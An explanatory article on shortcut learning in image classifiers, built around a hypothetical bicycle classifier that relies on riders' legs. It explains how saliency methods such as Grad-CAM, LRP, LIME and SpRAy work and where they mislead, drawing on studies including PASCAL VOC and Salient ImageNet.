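# When an image classifier recognises a bicycle by the rider's legs: saliency maps, spurious correlations and shortcut learning

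## How a classifier can be right about a bicycle for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, scores each label on a fixed list, such as "bicycle", "dog" or "teapot", and gives the label with the highest score as its answer. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers show the network many correctly labelled photographs and adjust it until its answers match the labels, rather than writing its rules by hand. This works very well, but it doesn't determine what in the picture the answer depends on. A network can get the right label by relying on something that usually appears beside the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it causes the network to fail when the object appears without the thing it relies on.

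Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a woman cycling down a street as "bicycle". A saliency map, which shows how much each region of the photograph contributed to the "bicycle" score, is brightest on her legs and much dimmer on the wheels and frame. The classifier seems to have recognised the bicycle by its rider.

The rider's legs are an illustrative example. There seems to be no published experiment that isolates them, so the evidence has to come from studies of riders, bicycles, and other objects with other companions. *SpurLens* (2025) measures how much the accuracy of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, depends on an item that accompanies the object. For bicycles, the item was a basket for four of the models, with accuracy gaps of 10 to 16.5 points. For GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, it was a water bottle, with a gap of 27.3 points.

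People often say that a classifier "pays attention" to the legs. The word here means influence on the score. It has nothing to do with the attention layers of a transformer, a common network design in which "attention" names a particular computation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a definition that fits. Take the score for the label on the original photograph, remove the cue while leaving the rest of the scene alone, and take the score again:

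effect of the cue = score with the cue − score without it

If the label's score is higher with the cue than without it, the cue counted as evidence for the label, even when the label stays the same. For example, if "bicycle" scores 9 with the legs and 6 without them, and the runner-up scores 4 both times, the answer is "bicycle" either way, but the legs contributed 3 points. Saliency maps estimate this influence for each region of the image. The simplest method covers one patch after another with a black box, as Google PAIR demonstrates on pictures of cats and dogs.

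### What training leaves open

During training, the network computes its scores from the pixels of a photograph. A formula called the loss turns the gap between those scores and the correct label into a single number. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, each slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats with the next photographs through the whole collection, usually many times.

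The training label "bicycle" applies to the whole photograph, which also contains a street, a helmet, some sky and a pair of legs, and nobody marks which part is the bicycle. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a similar case with birds, where a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds gets images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) distinguish the "what" of a prediction, the label, from the "how", the cues behind it. They write that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using spurious cues alone. A car classifier, for example, could rely on the highway in the background.

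A classifier can learn the wrong cue partly because, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. Which one it finds depends partly on how easy it is to learn, according to Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once an easy cue fits most of the photographs, the loss does little to push the network towards a harder one. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) investigates shortcut cues in the large general-purpose collections on which developers train foundation models, so the concern is not limited to small datasets.

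### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core for a label if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. Their example of a spurious feature is fingers for the label "band aid". For "bicycle", wheels are core and the rider, including the legs, is spurious. The basket and the water bottle are less clear-cut because people fasten them to the bicycle, but many bicycles have neither, so they count as spurious on this definition.

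Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "spurious". In statistics it describes a correlation that is not causal, but Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. The papers instead judged a cue by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, would be used by a person, or did harm. Whether a rider's legs count as a spurious cue depends on which of these tests is applied. The legs are not part of the bicycle, and they do not help a classifier recognise a parked one. But a person who sees a cyclist's head and shoulders moving along behind a hedge will also conclude that there is a bicycle, so the comparison with human judgement does not obviously count against the cue. The harm depends on how the classifier is used, since the same error matters little in an album of holiday pictures and rather more in a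 system that looks for bicycles blocking a fire exit. Relevance depends on the task, and if the label were "cycling", the legs would be part of what it means.

A context cue is evidence for an object that comes from its surroundings or from things that usually accompany it. Roads and riders are both context cues for a bicycle. Unlike road or sky, a rider's legs have a definite outline and lie right across the object. A thigh and a shin meeting at the knee look a little like two tubes of a frame. Here, "pseudo-shape cue" (not an established term) means a region that supports the class label and has a definite outline other than the object's own. It is an open question whether any network treats legs as a stand-in for the shape of a bicycle.

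A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but can break elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts* traces such links to two sources. Some exist in the world, because moving bicycles have riders. Others come from how people collect the data, for example if photographers prefer to photograph races rather than bicycle racks. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a link, so it works on data like the training data and fails when the link breaks. The rider is a spurious feature of the photograph whether or not a network uses it, so finding out whether a particular network has learned a shortcut takes an experiment on that network.

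### A horse that could not count

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran such an experiment more than a century ago on Hans, a horse in Berlin. Hans's owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions about sums, dates and spelling, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. A commission looked into the performances in 1904 and found no trickery. Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. When shown numerals on cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials if the questioner knew it and in 8% if the questioner did not. He got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when the questioner did not. When he wore large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could still see the questioner and 6% of the time if he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made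 without meaning to when the taps reached the right number.

"Clever Hans behaviour" now means giving right answers by using a cue the examiner did not intend. Pfungst's method works almost unchanged for classifiers. The tester keeps the question the same, removes the suspected cue, and checks whether the answers are still right. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He got 72% of those 39 right. An observer who assumed he had not seen the questioner in those trials would have concluded that he did not need to see anyone. Someone who removes a rider's legs from a photograph but leaves their outline could likewise conclude wrongly that the classifier does not need the legs. The analogy is limited because Hans could not do arithmetic and had no other way to find the answer, whereas a classifier that uses the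 legs may also have learned to recognise the wheels.

### Rules that pass the test and rules that were meant

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Their toy task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger. The bicycle column in the table is an invented parallel.

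| Kind of rule | Stars and moons | Bicycles | Training images | New images of the same kind | Images that differ systematically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | "Star" if any pixel is white | "Bicycle" if it is daytime | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training image | Memorise each training photograph | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by location, or count white pixels | Go by the rider's legs | Passes | Passes | Fails |
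| Intended | Go by shape | Go by wheels and frame | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Developers usually test a classifier on photographs set aside at random from the same collection as the training images. This test catches overfitting, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because the spurious correlation is just as strong in the test photographs. To tell the two apart, developers need images with a distribution shift, a systematic difference from the training images, such as stars in the other corners or bicycles without riders.

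Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers on the stars and moons. It did very well on new images of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the locations changed, so it had learned location. Nothing in the training images could have shown it that people cared about shape. A network's design can rule out some shortcuts, though. Their paper gives the example of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image and so could not have taken the location shortcut. This makes a claim in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, the same researchers' popular version of the article, a little too strong: that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer one valid rule to another. A convolutional network could still easily learn a filter that responds to bent legs.

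### How far legs alone would go

An example with invented numbers shows how accurate a bad rule can be. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of bicycles, 80% of which show a rider's legs, and 1,000 photographs of other things, 5% of which show legs in a similar position, such as those of a rider on a horse or a man on a bar stool.

| | Riding legs | No riding legs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
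| Something else | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A classifier that labels a photograph "bicycle" exactly when it detects riding legs gets 800 + 950 = 1,750 of the 2,000 photographs right, or 87.5%. The probability that a photograph shows a bicycle is 50% overall, but 800/850, or about 94%, when riding legs are visible. The rule misses all 200 bicycles without a rider, including every parked one, so it would find almost none of the bicycles in a shop's catalogue.

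An 80% rate is plausible for real data. In the training set of Open Images, a large public collection, a person appears in 90.7% of the images that contain a guitar, according to *1st Place Solutions for OpenImage2019* (2020), which describes winning entries in an object detection contest. The winning team deliberately used this link. When their system had detected a guitar with high confidence and a person with lower confidence, they raised its confidence in the person.

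By the same arithmetic, a classifier that scores 97% must be using something other than legs in many of the photographs, although that could be another spurious feature, such as a helmet. The two-way choice also makes legs look more decisive than they would be with many labels. They are 16 times as common with bicycles as without (80% against 5%), which turns even odds into odds of 16 to 1. If "bicycle" were one of 1,000 equally common labels and the 5% held across all the others, legs would raise its probability from 0.1% to only about 1.6%, so the classifier would need other cues as well. Suppose the visible part of a frame already gave odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "bicycle". If frame and legs are independent evidence, the legs raise the odds to 64 to 1, and the probability from 80% to about 98%.

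### Four readings of the bright patch

At least four different things could be true when a saliency map is brightest on the rider's legs, and more than one of them can be true of the same photograph.

- The legs alone suffice. The classifier would answer "bicycle" for a person in a cycling posture with no bicycle in the picture. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a spurious feature harmful when it has this much power, as when a classifier answers "hummingbird" for a feeder with no bird at it.
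- The legs add to evidence from the bicycle. Without them the score drops, perhaps by a lot, but wheels and frame can still win the label, and a parked bicycle in plain view gets the right answer.
- The map is too coarse to separate legs from frame. Singla and Feizi show a heatmap that covers both a cougar and some wires. Only a second technique, which altered the image so as to strengthen the network's response, made it clear that the response was to the wires. A cyclist's legs lie across the frame, so a blurred patch over the one will usually take in some of the other.
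- The map misreports the model. The patch is bright because of the way the method computes it, and removing the legs would hardly change the score.

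## How saliency maps are made and what they have exposed

The method used to make the map partly determines which of these readings fits a photograph. Heatmaps can show different quantities, so two heatmaps of the same cyclist can disagree without either being wrong. The four most common methods are the input gradient, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LIME.

### The input gradient

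The simplest of the four comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). A program runs the photograph through the network, takes the score S for "bicycle", and works out for every pixel how fast S would change if the value of that pixel, xᵢ, changed very slightly:

sᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

This takes a single backward pass through the network, much like the one that training uses to adjust the network's internal numbers. S is the raw score, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) specifies, not the probability that softmax, the network's last step, derives from it. The probability of "bicycle" can rise just because the score for "motorbike" falls, which would muddle the map. The map is brightest where sᵢ is furthest from zero.

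The gradient measures how much a tiny change to a region would alter a score, and a region can contribute a lot to the score even if such a change would barely alter it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, saw this in a network that played the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Gradient maps were brighter around the ball than on it, apparently because a ball in those places would have changed the network's scores the most. The gradient maps also showed nothing at the tunnel the network was opening through the bricks, although LRP maps of the same network were bright there. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

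### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of small grids, called channels. A channel records where in the picture one learned pattern turned up and how strongly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, usually works on the last of these stacks:

1. For each channel k, compute the gradient of the score S with respect to every cell of its grid Aₖ.
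2. Average those gradients over the grid. The average, αₖ, is the weight of the channel for this label.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add them up cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero: map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph by interpolation.

A Grad-CAM map shows where in an image the patterns that raise the score for one label appear. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps each cover the matching animal. Selvaraju and colleagues found that finer maps based on pixel gradients were nearly the same for both labels.

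The drawback is low resolution. ResNet-50, a common design, reduces a photograph 224 pixels square to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so the map has only 49 numbers, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a bicycle 175 cm long spans 196 of the 224 pixels. One cell then covers about 29 cm of the scene in each direction. The main triangle of the frame is about two cells wide and two cells high, and the rider's legs cross the same cells. A frame tube is about 4 pixels wide and a shin about 12, so both can fit in one cell, which gets a single number. The map would look the same whether a cell's value of 5 came from adding 2 from a channel that responds to tubes and 3 from a channel that responds to knees, or came entirely from the tube channel.

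Interpolation then spreads the 49 numbers smoothly over 50,176 pixels, which makes the map look more precise than it is. A bright patch that seems to follow the thigh may get its shape from the interpolation. Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got progressively worse at earlier layers. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the coarse map by a fine-grained gradient map and can bring out the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat. It would probably not help much with a cyclist, because the fine-grained map hardly depends on the label and would tend to outline both the bicycle's tubes and the rider's legs within a bright cell.

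### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP works at the level of pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it as a way of dividing the score itself among the parts of the picture. A program starts with the score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron received from the neurons below it. If xᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to neuron j, the contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the relevance of neuron i is

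Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

where h runs over all the neurons that feed into j. For example, take a neuron with a relevance of 10 that receives 6 from an input responding to bent legs and 4 from an input responding to spokes. The program assigns 6 to the first input and 4 to the other. It repeats this down to the pixels, and since each step only divides up what is there, the pixel scores add up to the output:

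Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Because the scores add up, a researcher can also total them over any region. Totals for the legs and for the visible parts of the bicycle, each outlined separately, would show how many points of the "bicycle" score LRP assigns to each, without the problem of the coarse grid.

The scores can add up to the correct total even when they are assigned to the wrong parts of the image. Swapping the scores of the legs and the wheels, for example, would leave the sum unchanged. The basic formula is also unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Practitioners therefore add a small constant to the denominator or handle positive and negative contributions separately. These rules give somewhat different maps, and with the added constant the scores no longer add up exactly to the total.

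### LIME

LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any system that turns an input into a score. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set out the version for images, with its default settings:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, typically about 100 of them.
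2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every patch has an even chance of staying as it is or of turning into a flat area of its own average colour.
3. Run each copy i through the classifier and record the score yᵢ.
4. Find the coefficients β that best predict the scores from the patches, by minimising Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)². Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if copy i kept patch j and 0 if not, and the weight πᵢ is larger for copies that kept more of the photograph. The software also adds a small penalty for large coefficients.
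5. Highlight the patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The coefficient of a patch estimates how much it adds to the score on average, across many versions of the picture with other parts missing too. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar". The highlighted patches included the fretboard, which made the mistake easy to understand. Their better-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

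A linear formula over patches cannot represent everything a classifier does. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no single patch is responsible. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME gives for a simple detector that responds only when the whole of a shape is visible, and found that each patch's coefficient roughly halves with every additional patch the shape covers. A cyclist's thigh in black leggings may well be a single patch, while the thin tubes of the bicycle frame, with bits of street between them, are likely to fall into several. LIME could then rank the leg above the frame because of how it divided the photograph, even if the classifier depended equally on both.

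### One classifier, several answers

A small invented classifier shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose it detects a bicycle frame and a rider's legs, gives 10 points for each, and caps the total at 10. A photograph with either or both scores 10. The table gives each method's result for a photograph with both.

| Method | What it measures | Legs | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 0 | 0 |
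| Grad-CAM | Presence of patterns, weighted by the effect of a tiny change | 0 | 0 |
| LRP | Share of the score | 5 | 5 |
| LIME | Average effect over many altered copies | 5 | 5 |
| Removing one part | Effect of that part while the other stays | 0 | 0 |

The total is well above the cap, so a slight change in either part leaves the score unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, and Grad-CAM takes its weights from such gradients. LRP divides the 10 points equally between the two parts. For LIME, three of the four combinations of parts score 10 and the fourth scores 0, so the average is 7.5. The copies that keep the legs average 10. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when all copies have equal weight, the legs' coefficient is twice the difference between these averages, which is 5.

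These numbers are all correct, but someone who saw a dark gradient map and then found that removing the legs did not lower the score might conclude that the classifier ignores legs. In fact, it would label a person in a riding posture "bicycle" even with no bicycle present. Real networks are much more complicated than this example, and researchers have tested separately how reliably maps reveal a known shortcut.

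### The horse tag and the water under the boats

The best-known discoveries made with saliency maps come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. It was a standard test for image classifiers for years. The group that developed LRP used LRP to compare how two now-obsolete classifiers labelled these photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, which does not use a neural network. It describes small patches of a greyscale picture by their edges, summarises how these descriptions differ from 256 typical ones, and uses a linear formula to score the label from that summary. The other was a convolutional network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 labels, and then on PASCAL photographs.

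The neural network and the Fisher vector classifier were about equally good at finding horses. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) made LRP maps of both and found that the network's relevance lay on the horse, whereas nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner of the picture, where there was a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that about a fifth of the horse images had such tags, which came from an online archive of horse pictures. The tags were in both the training and test images, so using them raised a classifier's score on the usual test.

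The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score, and in the published example the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The network's score hardly changed. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the map alone, because they show that both removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's output.

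Similarly, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance for "boat" lay on the water in the lower part of the picture, and the boats often counted against the label because they hid some of the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat". For the network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier summarises eight areas of the picture separately, so its formula can easily give weight to whatever is at the bottom left. The network had already learned what animals and vehicles look like from the more varied photographs in ImageNet. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot show how much each matters, because the two systems differed in both design and training data.

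The network also used some context cues. On some boat pictures, it treated people sitting or working on board as evidence for "boat", which Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute to the "person" label also appearing on almost a third of boat images. Like a cyclist on a bicycle, these people appear with the object and directly on top of it. The Fisher vector classifier treated a person in front of the water as evidence against a boat, so the same cue can have opposite effects in different classifiers.

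### Why the legs count as bicycle

To go beyond single pictures, Bach and colleagues defined a measure of how much a classifier relies on context. PASCAL photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn tightly around each labelled object. The outside-inside relevance ratio compares the positive relevance on either side of it:

μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside the box)

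A high ratio means the surroundings matter a lot. The table shows the ratio for four kinds of object, along with the average precision, which measures how well each system ranked pictures of the object above other pictures.

| Object | Ratio, Fisher vectors | Ratio, network | Precision, Fisher vectors | Precision, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 79.1% | 88.1% |
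| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.23 | 66.4% | 79.7% |

The bicycle ratios are low for both systems, about 0.20 for Fisher vectors and 0.23 for the network. Bach and colleagues suggest that a street does little to identify a bicycle because cars and motorbikes appear in streets too. They also show a Fisher vector map on which the wheels are relevant to the bicycle label.

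The ratio is nearly useless, though, for detecting whether a classifier relies on the rider's legs. The box around a bicycle runs from the ground to the handlebars and from one wheel to the other, so it contains most of the legs, which hang between the saddle and the pedals. A classifier that relied only on the legs would have a ratio close to zero, the best possible result. Only the rider's upper body would count as context. Bach and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, giving the example of an aeroplane photographed during take-off, whose slanting body leaves a lot of background inside its box.

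The ratio is also easy to misread as the percentage of positive relevance that falls outside the box. It compares averages per pixel, so that percentage also depends on the size of the box. A ratio of 0.20 puts about 23% of the positive relevance outside a box that covers 40% of the picture, and about 44% outside one that covers 20%.

### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

An average over a whole category can hide a cue that matters in only some of the pictures. The Fisher vector ratio for horses, 0.40, is lower than the one for birds, 0.61, and gives no hint of the tag. Looking through thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups automatically:

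1. Make an LRP map for every photograph with a given label.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, in this case 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which turns the collection into a network of neighbours.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links (the graph Laplacian). Each eigenvalue of exactly zero corresponds to a group with no links to the rest, and a few values near zero followed by a sudden jump indicate groups that are almost separate.
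5. Have a person look at examples from each group and work out what they have in common.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for the label "horse" into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two were both due to the tag, which sits in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. These groups did not appear when the researchers sorted the photographs instead of the maps. The network's horse maps formed a single group.

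SpRAy also revealed that the network was using padding added to photographs as evidence for "aeroplane", which nobody had noticed when inspecting its maps by hand. One small group of aeroplane maps was bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so its developers had filled out wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. When the photograph showed an aeroplane in flight, this produced smooth strips of blue.

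Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by filling the strips in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score, random noise the most and plain sky blue the least. On photographs of other things, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network's outside-inside ratio for aeroplanes was the lowest of all 20 categories. The strips were an additional cue rather than the main one, like a rider's legs when the wheels and frame would be enough for the label "bicycle".

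Both systems found horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. The network's maps placed the relevance on the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and on the riders' bent knees, which suggests that the network was not using the hurdles as a cue. This is close to the example of the cyclist's legs, but the evidence is much weaker than for the tag or the blue strips. It rests on a few example pictures, and the researchers did not remove the knees to see whether the score fell.

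SpRAy might well separate parked bicycles from ridden ones if the relevance moved from the wheels to the middle of the picture whenever a rider was present. It could not show whether the relevance in the middle belonged to the legs or the frame, because it compares where maps are bright, and the legs and frame share many of their cells on a 20 by 20 grid.

### Newer measures

Later work has tried to put a number on the overlap between a map and a suspected cue. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare two maps after scaling each so that its values add up to 1. ("Attention map" here means a Grad-CAM map.) With M and N for the scaled maps, the score is

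Σ MN / Σ ((M + N)/2)²

where both sums run over all cells. Identical maps score 1 and maps without any overlap score 0. Two maps that each cover two cells evenly and share one of them score 0.67. One of the two maps can be an outline of the object, which gives a "mask score", or a map for a different label, which gives a "heatmap score".

They tested the measure on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, by training 20 networks at each of several levels of bias. As the share of birds on the matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the overlap between the map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%. In relative terms, overlap fell by about 42% and accuracy by about 74%, so a moderate drop in overlap can accompany a severe failure.

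Serianni and colleagues' most useful result for the cyclist example is a case where overlapping saliency maps wrongly suggested that networks were relying on a spurious cue. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as "eyeglasses" and "male", the maps for those two labels overlapped strongly, with a score of 0.86, although the labels themselves were only weakly correlated. Serianni and colleagues suspected that both maps highlighted the area around the eyes for separate reasons. To test this, they trained new networks to predict "male", some on faces with glasses and others on faces without. The networks trained on faces with glasses relied mainly on the mouth, which showed that the original networks had been using features of the eyes that glasses cover, not the glasses themselves.

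As Serianni and colleagues acknowledge, a saliency map records location but not shape, colour or texture, so it cannot separate two cues in the same place. A strong overlap between a "bicycle" map and a "person" map would be just as ambiguous, because a cyclist's legs are in front of the frame. Their way of resolving the ambiguity might work for bicycles too, by training some networks only on ridden bicycles and others only on parked ones, then measuring how far the maps shift.

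Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, deal with the possibility that a network uses different shortcuts in different pictures. SpRAy can find such groups, they note, but it takes a person to decide which of them are shortcuts. Their method compares three networks instead:

- the network under examination, trained on data in which the label and the suspected companion nearly always go together
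- a reference network for the same label, trained on data in which they go together about as often as not
- a network trained on the balanced data to detect the companion.

For bicycles, the companion would be a rider. The balanced data would need plenty of parked bicycles, and plenty of people without bicycles.

For each photograph, a program ranks the regions by their brightness on each network's map. It removes whatever the reference network's ranking predicts from the rankings of the first network and the companion network, then measures how well the remainders agree. Where they agree, the first network resembles the companion in a way that the label alone does not explain. The agreement can also come from regions that both networks used less than expected, so a bright region on the resulting map is not always one that the first network relied on. The program then sorts these maps into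 groups, usually eight, and allows a photograph to belong partly to several.

Achara and colleagues applied this to five collections, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, and to both a convolutional network and a transformer. In the face collection, the label was "blond" and blond men were rare in training. Of the ten photographs most typical of one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the network got nine wrong. This is an extreme case, because they chose to display the groups with the most errors. In a fairer test, they used half of the test images to learn which groups were risky, then picked out the riskiest fifth of the other half. Across the collections, that fifth contained clearly more than a fifth of the errors.

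They also covered the regions that the maps identified, an eighth of the picture at a time. Covering the regions tied to the label lowered accuracy more than covering random regions did, for every collection and network except the convolutional network on skin lesions. Covering the shortcut regions had a weaker and less consistent effect. Accuracy often stayed about the same or improved, but the gap between the best and worst groups sometimes widened, as it did on Waterbirds. Achara and colleagues do not consider these tests conclusive, because a photograph with squares missing is unlike the ones the network was trained on.

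## Audits of the features inside ImageNet classifiers

To audit internal features, researchers start with a unit inside the network, one of the numbers computed just before the final scores, instead of a photograph. They collect the photographs in which that number is highest, mark where in each one the unit responds, and ask people whether the marked region is the object named by the label. If a unit responds to riders in many photographs and raises the score for a bicycle label, riders are a cue for that label across the collection.

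Two earlier experiments had found similar cues. In 2015, Google engineers altered an image step by step to raise a network's score for "dumbbell", and the dumbbells that appeared had arms attached. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE, which cuts the photographs for a label into pieces, groups the pieces that a network represents similarly, and estimates how much each group matters to the label. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The arms are a closer parallel to a cyclist's legs than the jerseys are, because they touch the object and have a definite outline.

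### The Salient ImageNet procedure

Singla and Feizi made the search systematic. They used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in the layer before the scores. The score for label i is a weighted sum of those units:

score = Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼ + bᵢ

Here rⱼ is the value of unit j, wᵢⱼ is its weight for label i, and bᵢ is a constant. A unit's importance for a label is its weight times its average value over the training photographs that the network gives that label. If a unit averages 2 on those photographs and has a weight of 0.3, it adds an average of 0.6 points to the score. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important units for each label.

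Their network was adversarially trained, meaning its developers also trained it on photographs with small alterations designed to fool it. Units in such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, and this network gets only 57.9% of ImageNet's test photographs right.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then judged each unit. They saw the five photographs the unit responded to most strongly, a heatmap of each, and versions altered to strengthen the response further. They also saw the label's definition and three sample photographs of the object. The workers decided whether the highlighted area showed part of the main object, a separate object or background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each unit, and it counted as spurious for the label if at least three chose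 "separate object" or "background".

In the first round, which covered 232 labels, 160 of 1,160 pairs of label and unit were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 labels. Of the 5,000 pairs, workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious. At least one unit was spurious for 357 labels, and all five were spurious for 15. The true number of spurious cues is probably higher, because workers judged only the five most important units for each label, and in the first round spurious cues were more common among the fourth and fifth units than among the first three.

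Five photographs are a small sample, so other workers checked whether the heatmaps still marked the same thing in a sample from the 260 photographs with the strongest response, about a fifth of a label's training set. The heatmaps did so for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones.

### Riders on a tandem

ImageNet has no plain "bicycle" label. One of the nearest is "bicycle-built-for-two", a tandem. In the Salient ImageNet record for that label and unit 1274, all five workers judged that the unit responded to a separate object. One wrote "Focus is on the rider instead of bicycle", two mentioned humans, and a fourth mentioned "players". For unit 191, four of the five workers chose "separate object" and named people or the rider. The fifth thought the focus was on the bike, with a confidence of 1.

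For Salient ImageNet's *feature 1876*, by contrast, four of the five workers chose "main object", and three of them mentioned wheels. At least two of the five most important units for the tandem label therefore respond to riders, and at least one responds to the tandem itself. This is consistent with the rider adding to the evidence from the bicycle, and it is more direct evidence about riders than any of the PASCAL saliency maps.

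But the workers did not mention legs. The units could be responding to helmets, backs or bent knees, or to two people sitting one behind the other, which is a much better clue to a tandem than a single rider is to a bicycle. Several explanations appear in both records in almost the same words, so some of the same people probably judged both units, and the nine votes for "separate object" are probably not all independent.

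"Mountain bike" has no spurious unit among its top five, but the network could still have used the riders. A unit that responds to riders might have ranked sixth, or a unit might respond to rider and frame together, and workers could easily have judged such a unit core.

Some workers named legs, but for labels unrelated to cycling. Three of the five workers who judged Salient ImageNet's *feature 1535* for "bikini" mentioned legs, and a fourth mentioned limbs. One of the five who judged *feature 591* for "miniskirt" wrote that legs are not part of a miniskirt. So legs can be a cue, at least when they are bare and next to the labelled clothing. These records contain nothing about legs in a riding position.

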